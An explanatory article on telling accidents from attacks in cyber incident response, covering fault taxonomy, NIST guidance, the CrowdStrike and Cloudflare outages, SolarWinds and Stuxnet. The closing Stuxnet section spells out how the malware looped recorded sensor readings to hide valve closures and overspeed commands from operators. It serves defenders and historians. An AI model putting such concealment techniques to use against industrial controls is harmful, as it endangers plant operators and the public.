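# Telling accidents from attacks in cybersecurity incident response

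## What makes an incident an accident or an attack

In cybersecurity, an incident is an event that harms or endangers a computer system or a machine it controls, whatever the cause. An accident is a harmful event that nobody intended, caused by a defect, a mistake or a natural event. An attack is an unauthorised action meant to gain access to a system, disrupt it or damage it. Incident response is the work of detecting an incident, limiting the harm, finding the cause and restoring service. Responders have to decide whether they face an accident or an attack, often while the evidence still fits both.

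A floodgate operator compares the water-level sensor's reading with the physical scale at the gate and finds that they disagree. The sensor may have worn out, or someone may have tampered with it. If it has worn out, replacing it fixes the problem. If someone tampered with it, the new sensor may soon report wrong levels too. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* that replacing the part does not close the attacker's way in. A false reading can cause the gate to close and hold up cargo ships, or to open and flood the land behind it. Chockalingam and colleagues built a probability model for this case because operators had little else to help them decide between the two causes.

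A programmable controller sits between the sensor and the gate. It is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and follows a program to drive motors, pumps and valves. An industrial control system consists of controllers, sensors and the screens operators use to watch the plant. In such a system, a false reading can make a controller move equipment wrongly. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes a simulated attack on a water network in which a tank sensor reports less water than the tank holds, so a controller keeps a valve open when the tank must already be overflowing. The simulated attackers also hide the attack from the operators by replacing the live data with data from the same hour of a normal day.

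Sensors that read too low can make a reservoir overflow with no attacker involved. This happened in December 2005 at Taum Sauk, a mountaintop reservoir that the power company Ameren ran in Missouri. The sensors didn't show that the reservoir was full, and the last pump kept running until water had been spilling over the top for six or seven minutes, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials. The embankment gave way, and the flood injured five people.

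Physical measurements alone may not distinguish an attack from an accident. In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) show that a statistical detector using pressure readings from a test water network could not distinguish a leak staged as an attack from a similar leak caused by a fault. They also interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers, of whom 18 had no method for telling an attack from a fault. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list four possible causes of an alarm in a water network, each with its own response. An attack calls for incident response, a burst pipe for a repair crew and a faulty instrument for a maintenance ticket, while an unusual but harmless rise in demand needs no action.

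### Four questions in one

The question "Was it an attack?" combines several others that an investigator does better to answer separately: what failed, whether someone caused it deliberately, who that was, and what they wanted. Answering the first means finding the fault, the defect or error that makes a system stop working as it should. Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an act. Intent is what the actor was trying to bring about, as distinct from what resulted.

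An incident can be clearly deliberate even when the attackers' aim is harder to determine. In April 2025 hackers got into the control system of the dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway and opened its floodgates. About 7.2 million litres ran out over four hours before operators noticed and took back control (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, 2026). Anyone on the internet could reach the control screen, and only a weak password protected it. The intrusion was clearly deliberate, and the Norwegian authorities attributed it to Russia and classed it as hybrid warfare. The hackers' aim is less clear. The river was well below its flood capacity and nobody was hurt, but the hackers would have opened the same gates whether they wanted a flood and misjudged the river or only wanted to show that they could.

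An attack does not have to cause damage either. In 2013, Iranian hackers entered the control system of the Bowman Avenue Dam in New York State and obtained its water levels and the status of its gate. They could not move the gate because staff had disconnected it for maintenance. Their entry was still an attack, because the definition depends only on the act and its purpose.

Investigators of the Taum Sauk reservoir collapse could say who had acted, but the reason remained an open question. The reservoir had backup probes that were supposed to shut the plant down if water touched them. Ameren employees had raised the probes too high for the water to reach, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). A state report, covered by the Southeast Missourian, named the plant's manager and a contractor as the people who had moved them, a year before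 the collapse. An Ameren engineer thought they had probably done so because waves kept setting the probes off unnecessarily. If he was right, they moved the probes to stop false alarms and did not mean to empty the reservoir, so the collapse was an accident even though the act was deliberate.

Much of the evidence on such questions comes from logs, the records a computer writes as it runs. They record which account signed in, from what address, what command it gave and when. Industrial plants commonly also keep a database of past readings and valve positions. A log can tie a command to an account, but investigators must still infer whether the account's owner or someone with a stolen password gave the command, and then infer the motive. This is harder without records. Nobody at Taum Sauk had documented the resetting of the probes, and Ameren staff took the probes down on the day of the collapse.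 Missouri's top dam safety official later told the state's utility regulator that they should not have done so.

### The 2004 classification of faults

Engineers who guard against breakdowns and engineers who guard against intruders worked separately for a long time. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave them a common vocabulary. In it, a fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and if the error reaches the service that users receive, the service fails. Many errors never get that far. At the floodgate, corrosion in the sensor would be the fault, the false number in the controller's memory would be the error, and the gate closing for no reason would be the failure. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", so naming the fault means making a judgement about what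 caused the error.

They count hostile acts as faults, as well as defects, and call an attempt to break into a system a malicious fault. They sort faults by eight two-way distinctions, such as whether the fault is in hardware or software and whether it arose during development or in use. Of the 256 possible combinations, they consider 31 likely, since many of the distinctions do not apply to every fault. A power surge in a storm, for example, has no objective to classify.

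For telling accidents from attacks, two of the eight do most of the work. By *objective* the authors separate malicious faults, which someone introduces in order to harm the system, from non-malicious ones. By *intent* they separate deliberate faults from non-deliberate ones. A non-deliberate fault comes from a mistake, an action that the person did not intend and was not aware of. A deliberate, non-malicious fault comes from a bad decision: the person meant to do what they did, and it was the wrong thing to do. (The labels invite confusion. What an investigator calls intent, the result that someone was after, is closer to their "objective"; their "intent" covers only whether the person meant the act.)

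| | The person did not mean the act | The person meant the act |
|---|---|---|
| No wish to harm | Mistake: a software bug silences the alarms in a power company's control room | Bad decision: staff raise the backup probes at Taum Sauk |
| Wish to harm | Empty | Attack: hackers open the floodgates at Lake Risevatnet |

Silent alarms have also occurred in a real incident. Chockalingam and colleagues cite the blackout that struck Ontario and much of the north-eastern and midwestern United States, in which a bug in the alarm software left operators unaware that they needed to redistribute power.

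The cell for malicious faults that are not deliberate is empty because Avizienis and colleagues don't ask whether someone meant the act if that person had a harmful objective. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, therefore shows only a deliberate branch under malicious faults. *Threats to dependability*, a set of University of Pisa lecture slides on the same scheme, states that all malicious faults are deliberate. Natural faults, such as the slow decay of a cable, are not in the table.

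Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish accidents from incompetence. They do not call harmful mistakes and bad decisions accidental when the people or organisations responsible lacked the competence for the job they had taken on, and they expect a board of inquiry or a court to decide which cases those are. That is a question of blame, and it can wait. Someone who must get a gate working again can treat both kinds as accidents, because nobody meant any harm and there is no intruder to shut out.

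### Incidents with more than one cause

The table classifies single faults, but an incident often contains several. The most important case is an attacker using somebody else's mistake. For example, a programmer forgets to check whether incoming data fits into the memory set aside for it, and years later an intruder deliberately sends too much data and takes control of the machine. The missing check is a vulnerability, an internal fault that enables something from outside to harm the system, and the script that takes advantage of it is an exploit. Avizienis and colleagues class the flaw as non-malicious and non-deliberate and the use of the exploit as malicious, so this incident belongs in two cells.

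An incident in which an intruder exploits a programmer's accidental omission is still an attack, because a hostile act started it. But the omission and the intruder's act are both root causes, meaning underlying conditions or acts without which the incident would not have happened. An account that names only one of them can be correct, but relying on it alone would leave part of the repair undone. Developers also sometimes leave out protection knowingly, to save money or to make a system easier to use. If an intruder exploits that gap, the incident involves both a bad decision and an attack.

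Deliberate acts can also have unintended effects. A thief who breaks in to copy files may accidentally crash the server. The break-in is still an attack, even though the thief didn't intend the outage.

An attacker can also imitate several accidents at once. Frempong-Kore and colleagues studied the control of a spillway gate with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers list the ways each quantity that a plant controls might depart from normal. They listed 18 such deviations. The traditional method assumes that each has its own accidental cause, but an attacker inside the network can cause several together, in combinations that the ordinary safeguards cannot detect. Safety barriers that look independent may also depend on the same network.

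A device and its backup can fail together by accident, so a joint failure does not prove an attack. Ahmed and colleagues treat simultaneous changes in several devices as a sign of attack, arguing that faults strike at random, whereas an attacker has to alter several devices at once to stay hidden. Their argument has some force, but Taum Sauk is a strong counterexample. The main sensors there failed to show high water and the backup probes failed to catch it, with no attacker involved.

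### Updates, malware and overload

Ordinary office computers and web services present the same ambiguity in a few standard forms. A software update is a new version of a program, or new data for it, that the maker sends to machines already in use. Many machines may install the same update within a short time, so one defect can stop them all at once, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. Malware is software written to do harm. It includes worms and viruses, which spread from machine to machine; Trojan horses, which are disguised as something useful; and logic bombs, which lie idle until some condition sets them off. Some malware, such as Stuxnet, reaches the programmable controllers of industrial plants.

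Updates and malware both put new code on a machine, and if the machine then crashes, the crash looks the same to its user. Whether it was an accident or an attack depends on who sent the code and why. This distinction is not clean, because an attacker who breaks into a software company can hide malware inside a genuine update.

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable by using up the resources it needs, typically by sending it more requests than it can answer. A rush of real customers has the same effect, and so does a badly configured program that constantly repeats a failed request. In each case, the operator of an overloaded website sees a flood of traffic and has to work out from the logs where it comes from.

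### What each wrong verdict costs

Responders may treat an incident as an accident or as an attack, and either verdict may be right or wrong. For the sensor at the floodgate the four outcomes look like this:

| | The sensor had worn out | Someone had tampered with it |
|---|---|---|
| Responders treat it as an accident | Right: they replace the sensor and the gate works again | Missed attack: they replace the sensor and the attacker's way in stays open |
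| Responders treat it as an attack | False alarm: they hunt for an intruder who does not exist, and the worn sensor stays in place | Right: they close the way in and then restore the gate |

A false alarm in this sense is an accident treated as an attack. (Avizienis and colleagues use the phrase for a warning that goes off when nothing has failed. At the floodgate something has failed, and only the explanation is wrong.)

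The harm from a false alarm comes mostly from the response. According to Ahmed and colleagues, plants have decades of practice with faults. The process keeps running while a maintenance team investigates the deviation, and for a serious breakdown the team fits spare parts or switches to a redundant line. The response to a suspected attack is more drastic. The plant may shut down for hours and lose revenue, and talk of an attack causes panic. One interviewee objected to stopping a whole system on the assumption of an attack when a fault might have occurred.

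A missed attack is less disruptive at first, which is part of its danger, because work resumes while the attacker keeps whatever access they had. Chockalingam and colleagues warn that the wrong remedy delays recovery and may lead to further harm. Another of the 19 interviewees noted that if the incident does not count as an attack, nobody may do the forensic work or develop defences against a repeat. Because faults are frequent, Ahmed and colleagues suspect that a clever attacker could hide among the routine repairs. All this rests on the judgement of a small group, some of them researchers at test plants, in a self-described opinion paper that names kinds of loss but gives no amounts.

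Mu and colleagues consider dismissing a real attack or a real fault as harmless the worst mistake in sorting alarms, and they designed their system around that premise. A fast model may settle an alarm by itself only if it finds the cause benign (normal operation or a faulty instrument) and a set of hand-written rules agrees. Everything else goes to a slower language model for review. Mu and colleagues assume this ranking of mistakes and do not measure it, but it implies that mistaking an attack for a rise in demand is worse than mistaking it for a burst pipe, because responders who suspect a burst will at least send a crew to the site, where the crew may find no burst, while a rise in demand gives them no reason to send anyone.

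Wrong verdicts are common even in a simulation where the researchers know every cause. The fast model scored between 0.62 and 0.64 on event types like those used to develop the system. This score averages performance over the four causes and would be 1 if every verdict were right. Responders therefore have to plan for both false alarms and missed attacks, and which is worse depends on the plant. In a factory that can stop safely, a false alarm means some lost production. At a floodgate in high water, taking the controls out of service to look for an intruder could cause a flood.

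## The first hours, before the cause is known

Much of the work in the first hours is the same for an accident and an attack, so responders can begin before they know which one they face. The order of the work matters, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence that would later show which it was.

1. Keep people safe.
2. Save the evidence that a restart would destroy.
3. List recent changes.
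4. Map which machines fail and which do not.
5. Test a rollback, which means undoing a suspected change to see whether the failure stops.
6. Search separately for signs of an intruder.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on most of these steps, though not in a single list. Its general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025), covers cybersecurity incidents, which NIST defines as events that endanger data or computers "without lawful authority" or that break laws or security policies. A faulty update that a customer had agreed to receive hardly fits that definition, so the guide is most useful once somebody suspects an attack. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), NIST's draft guide for manufacturers, also starts from attack scenarios. Before anyone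 suspects an attack, responders can turn to NISTIR 8428, NIST's framework for industrial control systems, which has a section headed "Is it a Malfunction or an Attack?"

A plant that treats every malfunction as a possible attack will miss no attack, but the constant false alarms will dull the response team's attention. Treating every malfunction as routine maintenance avoids these false alarms but may miss the opening stage of a real attack. NIST recommends first assuming a technical cause, because attacks on plant systems are rare, while keeping the security staff informed from the first call.

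The maintenance crew and the security analysts each do a quick check, and they close the case only if they agree. They ask whether the malfunction is known, whether it has a clear technical explanation, whether any security alerts match the physical symptoms, and whether anyone has recently done maintenance. If they disagree or can't solve the problem, engineers inspect the system in more depth. If the engineers find no technical cause, managers decide whether to treat the event as a suspected attack. The engineers can skip their inspection when the signs of an attack are clear, for example when ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) has hit several workstations.

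### Safety and evidence

When a system stops working, the people who depend on it often need the same help whether the cause is an accident or an attack. On the morning of 19 July 2024, tens of thousands of workstations at Duke University Health System in North Carolina showed blank blue screens. Duke's chief digital officer, Jeffrey Ferranti, first thought of ransomware, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Duke activated its hospital incident command system while the cause was still unknown.

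In an industrial plant the choice can be harder, because stopping and carrying on may both hurt people. NIST lists the safety effects of a shutdown among the factors managers should weigh when deciding whether to call in the response team. Until someone explains the failure, operators should also doubt the readings on their screens. At the floodgate, they should read the water level off the physical scale, which an intruder in the network cannot change.

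Restarting a machine is a common first repair, but it wipes the machine's working memory. Malware and encryption keys pass through that memory, and many industrial devices also keep their logs there. NIST suggests collecting data roughly in the order it is likely to vanish. The processor's registers and caches come first, then network traffic, memory, running processes and temporary files, then the hard drive, and finally logs and archives on other machines. The order can change. For example, if something is about to overwrite a valuable file on the hard drive, the responder copies that file before the memory. Logs of remote connections are also worth copying early, because intruders often use these connections and are likely to delete or alter the logs.

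Responders should photograph the screens and compute a hash of each file they copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Responders should also record their own actions and protect that record, as NIST advises in the general guide. When engineers connect to a controller to inspect it, they set off security alerts, and without a record an analyst could later mistake their commands for an intruder's.

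Repair and evidence preservation conflict at this point because operators want the plant running and investigators want time to examine it. No rule settles which should take priority. NIST tells responders in its general guide to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation, and accepts in its industrial framework that cleaning and restoring a system quickly is sometimes better than preserving it for analysis. The conflict is worst when the plant depends on a single controller with no spare. When many similar machines have failed, responders can set one or two aside untouched and restart the rest.

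Preparation helps most, because a plant that routinely copies its logs and controller programs elsewhere has less to save when something breaks. If equipment cannot be stopped, investigators can examine it while it runs, under safety supervision. They may learn more that way, since a controller's program is hard to understand without watching the controller's input and output signals.

Once responders believe an intruder is present, they face a different conflict. Watching the intruder may produce evidence, but it delays shutting them out, and NIST warns that the intruder could use that time to gain more access or break into other systems. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident may also already be running.

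### Changes, comparisons and rollbacks

A list of recent changes should cover events in the plant as well as new software. If pressure rises in a pipe, an operator may have closed a valve by hand, or malware may have altered a value in the controller. NIST therefore recommends keeping a logbook of plant events, including maintenance, shift changes, deliberate stoppages and new raw materials. At Taum Sauk, investigators might have learned from such a logbook why the staff had raised the backup probes.

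The list should also include data files that computers fetch or rebuild automatically. Staff easily overlook these files because they change all the time. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages both began with such a file.

A change made shortly before a failure may be unrelated to it. To check, responders compare the machines that failed with the ones still working. They note each machine's operating system and program versions, and whether it was online when the change went out. If the change is the only cause, machines that never received it should still work. Responders also need to explain why any machines that did receive it still work. If the change was a new file, for example, those machines may have an older version of the program that reads it.

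A rollback is a stronger test than a comparison. Responders restore the earlier version on a few machines and leave the others unchanged. If only the restored machines recover, the change is very probably responsible, and the team can roll back the rest. If the failures are intermittent, the recovery has to last longer than the earlier healthy periods before responders can rely on it. Responders should also check a backup for signs of compromise before restoring from it, as NIST advises, because an intruder may already have had access when it was made.

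A successful rollback doesn't show whether anyone meant the change to do harm, so responders have to search for an intruder separately. This search is preferably done by people who haven't already decided it was an accident, since examiners tend to find what they expect. They look for unfamiliar accounts, odd sign-ins, unexpected connections to outside addresses and tampering with security software. In an industrial plant, they also copy the program from each controller and compare its hash with that of a known good copy stored elsewhere.

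Logs on the machine are weak evidence, because an intruder may have edited them. If the plant also sends its logs to a central server, NIST recommends comparing the two sets, since entries missing from the machine's copy can show what an intruder wanted to hide. Responders should also check machines that seem healthy. NIST warns that checking only the known targets may leave an attack running elsewhere indefinitely. If nobody kept logs, the lack of recorded signs of an attack is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

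### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. Its software on each machine, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel on Windows. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a crash there brings down the whole machine. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends the sensors data files about new methods of attack.

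At 04:09 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), or 00:09 on the US east coast, CrowdStrike released one of these files to Windows machines. Machines that downloaded it began to crash, and CrowdStrike corrected the file at 05:27 UTC, according to its *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024). The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital* (2024) reported that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed.

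The mistake dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of check on how programs on the same computer exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the check's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read a 21st value. The file of 19 July required a comparison with that value. The sensor read memory past the end of its list of 20, and Windows crashed.

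A validation program had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values. The sensor had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike also did not release such files in stages, so crashes among a small first group of customers could not have alerted the company.

#### Who suspected an attack, and when

Several people who dealt with the crashes have said they first suspected an attack, but most said so in later accounts. Adam Landman, chief information officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, got a call at 1:45 a.m. in Boston (05:45 UTC). He told Healthcare Brew that September that he thought of a malicious attack because cartoon characters had appeared on displays (*A look at how Mass General Brigham recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). In Atlanta, a call at 3 a.m. woke Tyson Morris, the transit authority's chief information officer.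 According to the Daily Herald's *‘Hug your IT folks’*, his team wondered about a hack or a rogue employee, and nobody knew the cause for hours.

Joel Klein, who held the same post at a health system in Baltimore, believed for 40 minutes that ransomware had hit it, according to the Journal of AHIMA. He had some reason to, because an attack on the payments company Change Healthcare had disrupted hospitals across the country five months earlier.

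There are few records from the day itself. That evening, Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that the scale of the outage had raised fears of a major security breach. She also wrote that Michael Armer, RingCentral's security chief, "freaked out" when alerts reached him at 4 a.m. Associated Press' *Cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike said an issue that has caused major disruptions* (2024), timestamped 5:59 a.m., reports CrowdStrike's statement that the issue was not a cyberattack. If that time is US Eastern, the report appeared almost six hours after the faulty file went out.

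These sources show that people feared an attack, but they are poor evidence of how many did or how firmly. People who recall the outage later know its cause, and may remember a passing worry as a belief. Some remarks are also easy to misread. Jen Easterly, then director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recalled in August that the outage had struck her as "exactly what China wants to do", as SC Media reported. She was comparing the outage with the aims of Chinese hackers, not saying she had believed they caused it.

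Klein was relieved and changed his mind when he heard that the county's emergency call system had the same trouble, and later that airlines and other hospitals did too. His reasoning holds against one kind of attack, since a gang extorting a single hospital group would be unlikely to stop airlines as well. But others feared a major breach precisely because the outage was so widespread, and an attack through a supplier that all these organisations shared would have spread just as widely. An observation favours an accident only if it is more probable in an accident than in an attack, and a widespread outage is probable in both. The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number.

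#### What pointed to the update

Responders learned more from which machines crashed than from how many did. The update could affect only Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online between 04:09 and 05:27. Mac and Linux machines running Falcon kept working because they do not use that data file. That day, responders could learn that Mac and Linux machines were unaffected from a CrowdStrike statement passed on by the American Hospital Association (2024).

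Ferranti later said that of the 60,000 machines at Duke that ran the software, 40,000 received the faulty file and 22,000 of those crashed. The other 18,000 did not show the blue screen, so the file alone did not guarantee a crash. This fits CrowdStrike's explanation, in which a crash also required a recent enough sensor and a further event on the machine to trigger the check. Ferranti's figures don't show whether either condition accounts for the difference.

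The crashed machines held more direct evidence. When Windows crashes, it can save a crash dump, a record of what the machine was doing at that moment. The dump CrowdStrike published lists the company's own driver, csagent, as the module where the failure occurred. Within two hours, The Star reported, CrowdStrike had also found that deleting the data file stopped the crashes, which amounts to a successful rollback. A central correction to the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded the bad version, but staff had to repair many of the crashed ones individually. At Mass General Brigham they carried the repair code on a thumb drive, and Duke trained more than 100 people to do the work that day.

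Repairing each machine meant deleting the file that was the main piece of evidence. Because thousands of machines had crashed in the same way, this did little harm to the investigation as long as someone kept a copy of the file and a few crash dumps.

The Edge Malaysia (2024) reported that day that the crashes happened to overlap with disruptions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This could also have confused anyone mapping the failures that morning, since they could have found services that were down but had never received the CrowdStrike file.

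### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

A coincidence did more harm at Cloudflare, where engineers needed more than two hours to become confident of the cause. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, passing on legitimate requests and blocking hostile ones. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by the company's chief executive, traces the failure to a change in database permissions.

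The change let users of a database see details of some tables that it had hidden from them. Every five minutes, a program queried this database to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection, which estimates whether a request comes from a person or a machine. The file listed the features, or traits of a request, that the detection model used. The query did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it returned duplicates. The list grew from about 60 features to more than 200, but the software on Cloudflare's machines could accept at most 200. The longer list made the newer version of that software crash and return errors to visitors.

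| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Customers' sites begin to fail |
| 11:31 to 11:35 | An automated test detects the problem, and staff open an incident call |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | The team investigates high traffic and errors in a storage service, and tries limiting traffic and accounts |
| 13:05 | A bypass for two services reduces the harm |
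| 13:37 | The team is confident that the bot-detection file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | The team stops new versions of the file, and an old version works in a test |
| 14:30 | The team sends a correct file to the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Prince puts the start of the failures at 11:20 in his opening paragraph and at 11:28 in his timeline, which is 15 or 23 minutes after the database change. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, dates the first failures to about 11:30 in its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025).

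The team first suspected a large denial-of-service attack, partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which Prince writes was very unusual for an internal error. Engineers were gradually introducing the permission change across a group of database machines, so each time the program rebuilt the file, the result was good or bad depending on which machine had handled the query. The network recovered when a good file arrived and failed again with the next bad one. Eventually every database machine produced the bad file and the failure became constant.

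The regular timing was also a clue to the real cause. ThousandEyes describes a test that might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. A job that runs every five minutes explains this pattern more simply than an attack, though an attacker could keep the same schedule. This is easier to see afterwards than it was during the outage, when the team was also dealing with high traffic and a storage service that looked like the source of the trouble.

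Then Cloudflare's status page, where it tells customers about outages, went down as well. The page runs on other companies' equipment and does not depend on Cloudflare's network, so some of the team concluded that an attacker might be targeting both. Prince calls it a coincidence and does not say what brought the page down. Ahmed and colleagues proposed a rule for industrial plants that simultaneous trouble in several devices suggests an attack. Applied here, that rule would have wrongly suggested one.

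An attack also seemed likely because Cloudflare had recently seen a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Engineers in the internal chat worried that this was another. They were right to consider recent attacks, as Klein was in Baltimore. But a recent attack only makes another more probable, and does not show that an attack caused the current failure. The team's early attempts to limit traffic could not repair the bad file that had caused this one.

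Some evidence from outside Cloudflare suggested that a flood of traffic was not the cause. At 14:30 UTC that day, ThousandEyes reported that the network paths to Cloudflare looked clear, without unusual delays or lost data, while Cloudflare's servers were returning error codes. A flood big enough to fill the network links would normally slow them down. This was not conclusive, because attackers can also overload a server with requests that don't fill the links. In its later analysis, ThousandEyes added that the failures appeared to be concentrated among customers who used bot detection, which fits the true cause much more closely.

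Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the bot detection gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots turned away real people. Anyone who compared only error rates would have counted these customers as healthy, although they had the same bad file as the customers who did see errors.

When the team finally tested an old version of the file, it also stopped producing new ones, which made the result easier to trust. If a new file had still been arriving every five minutes, a few minutes of normal operation after the rollback could have been luck.

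Some customers had to act before they knew the cause. From about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, ThousandEyes saw organisations redirect their visitors around Cloudflare. This brought their sites back but gave up Cloudflare's protection. If the outage had been an attack on those sites, they would have removed their defences during it.

### When the trusted update is the attack

A complete list of recent changes at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare would have included the cause of each outage. The main objection to relying on such a list is that a trusted update may carry the attack.

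In December 2020 it became public that intruders had broken into SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and added a backdoor to updates for its Orion product. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates, and thousands of customers installed them, including US government departments. A customer who listed recent changes would have found a routine update from a known supplier. Matching changes to failures by time would not have helped either, because the malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks and its makers wanted to spy, so they had good reason to avoid causing a crash.

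A digital signature did not protect these customers, because it shows who released a file, not whether an intruder had altered it first. Comparing hashes has the same weakness when the reference copy comes from the supplier, since the tampered update will match it. In the general guide, NIST tells organisations to consider that a service provider may be compromised, and to include their security software when they monitor for tampering.

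The objection also applies to CrowdStrike. The timing, the pattern of crashed machines, the crash dump and the fix all show that the data file caused the crashes, but they would have looked the same if a saboteur inside CrowdStrike had written the file. To rule that out, somebody has to trace the file to its origin and examine what it does. The supplier can check who made the change and why, whether the released file matches the one its author wrote, and whether anyone has broken into the systems that build and send it. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, told The Cipher Brief that the first thing to look at is exactly what caused the problem. He thought CrowdStrike's analysis might make an internal mistake obvious, but he would not generalise from this case to others.

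In the CrowdStrike case, the examination supports the conclusion that the crash was an accident. CrowdStrike traced the crash to the missing 21st value and dated the mismatch to a release five months earlier. According to the company, an independent review confirmed that the flaw did not let anyone write to memory at will, which an intruder could have used to take control. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the code and the release process, but they had only begun when it published its analysis on 6 August.

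On the day of the outage, almost everyone depended on CrowdStrike's word about the cause. Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said she had called the company's chief executive, who reassured her that the outage was not malicious, according to The Cyber Post. He was right, but a supplier that had not yet noticed an intruder in its systems could have given the same assurance in good faith.

Customers cannot inspect a supplier's records, but they can search their own machines for an intruder. They look for anything the supposed defect does not explain, such as a new account or a connection to an unknown address, including on machines that received the update but did not crash. The search has to continue after the rollback. Removing a faulty file ends an accident of this kind, but an intruder who used the file to get in may have created another way back. NIST advises checking restored machines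 for signs of compromise before they return to normal use.

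## Attacks first taken for equipment failure

Responders compare machines or roll back a change only when a failure seems unusual to them. At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, machines broke so often that nobody had reason to suspect an attack when another one failed. The makers of Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, took advantage of this by designing it to wear out the machines a few at a time while the operators saw normal readings. An early version was apparently active by late 2007, but analysts discovered Stuxnet only in 2010, on computers outside the plant.

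### Why broken centrifuges looked normal

A gas centrifuge is a tall tube with a rotor that spins uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. At the time, Iran's Natanz plant linked its centrifuges by pipes into groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges were IR-1s, a model based on a European design from around 1970. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, analyzed Stuxnet in his laboratory and then studied television footage of the plant to work out what the code would do there. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), he writes that Iran never managed to run the IR-1 reliably, and concludes that it accepted constant breakage because it could build centrifuges faster than they crashed.

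The plant also had a protection system that made breakdowns easy to tolerate. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-closing valves. When a rotor began to shake, the system shut the valves to isolate the centrifuge, and staff replaced it while the rest of the cascade kept running. The control-room screen showed running centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. Press photographs of the Iranian president's visit in 2008 show a screen with two grey dots, which staff evidently saw no need to hide.

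Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. If attackers work this hard to imitate a common fault, an incident's resemblance to that fault is weaker evidence that it was an accident.

### How the code hid its effects

Stuxnet contained two attacks. The older one raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges by taking over the controllers that ran their protection system. Langner describes how it worked, and so does *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows nuclear programmes.

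1. The code placed itself between the controller's own program and the plant's sensors and valves. At first it passed every signal on unchanged.
2. When conditions in the plant matched a preset combination, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings.
3. It played those 21 seconds in a loop to the controller's program, and so to the alarms and the operators' screens.
4. It closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade while gas kept flowing in.
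5. It kept the exhaust valves shut, which would otherwise have released the excess pressure.
6. It stopped after a fixed time or when certain limits were reached, such as five times the normal pressure near the point where gas enters.

Small, separate pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code altered the controllers' calibration, the setting that converts a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure reading. With the wrong calibration, a controller would treat any signal as normal and never open its valve.

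Higher pressure strains the rotor, and if the pressure rises far enough, the gas turns solid and unbalances it. Langner thinks the attackers tried to avoid solidifying the gas, because that could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would easily have found the cause. He thinks the aim was to shorten the rotors' lives, so that they might break well after the code had stopped. An engineer who compared the times of the breakdowns with events in the plant might then have found no connection.

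The newer attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It took over smaller controllers, which set the motor speeds through devices called frequency converters. The normal speed was about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The code ordered 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it ordered the rotors to slow almost to a standstill and then return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes in all.

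The rotors probably didn't reach either of the extreme speeds that the code ordered. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used the rate of acceleration in the code to calculate that the rotors would have reached between 1,324 and 1,381 revolutions per second after 15 minutes, short of the ordered 1,410. The change in speed may still have broken them, because a rotor shakes violently at certain speeds and can break as it passes through those speeds.

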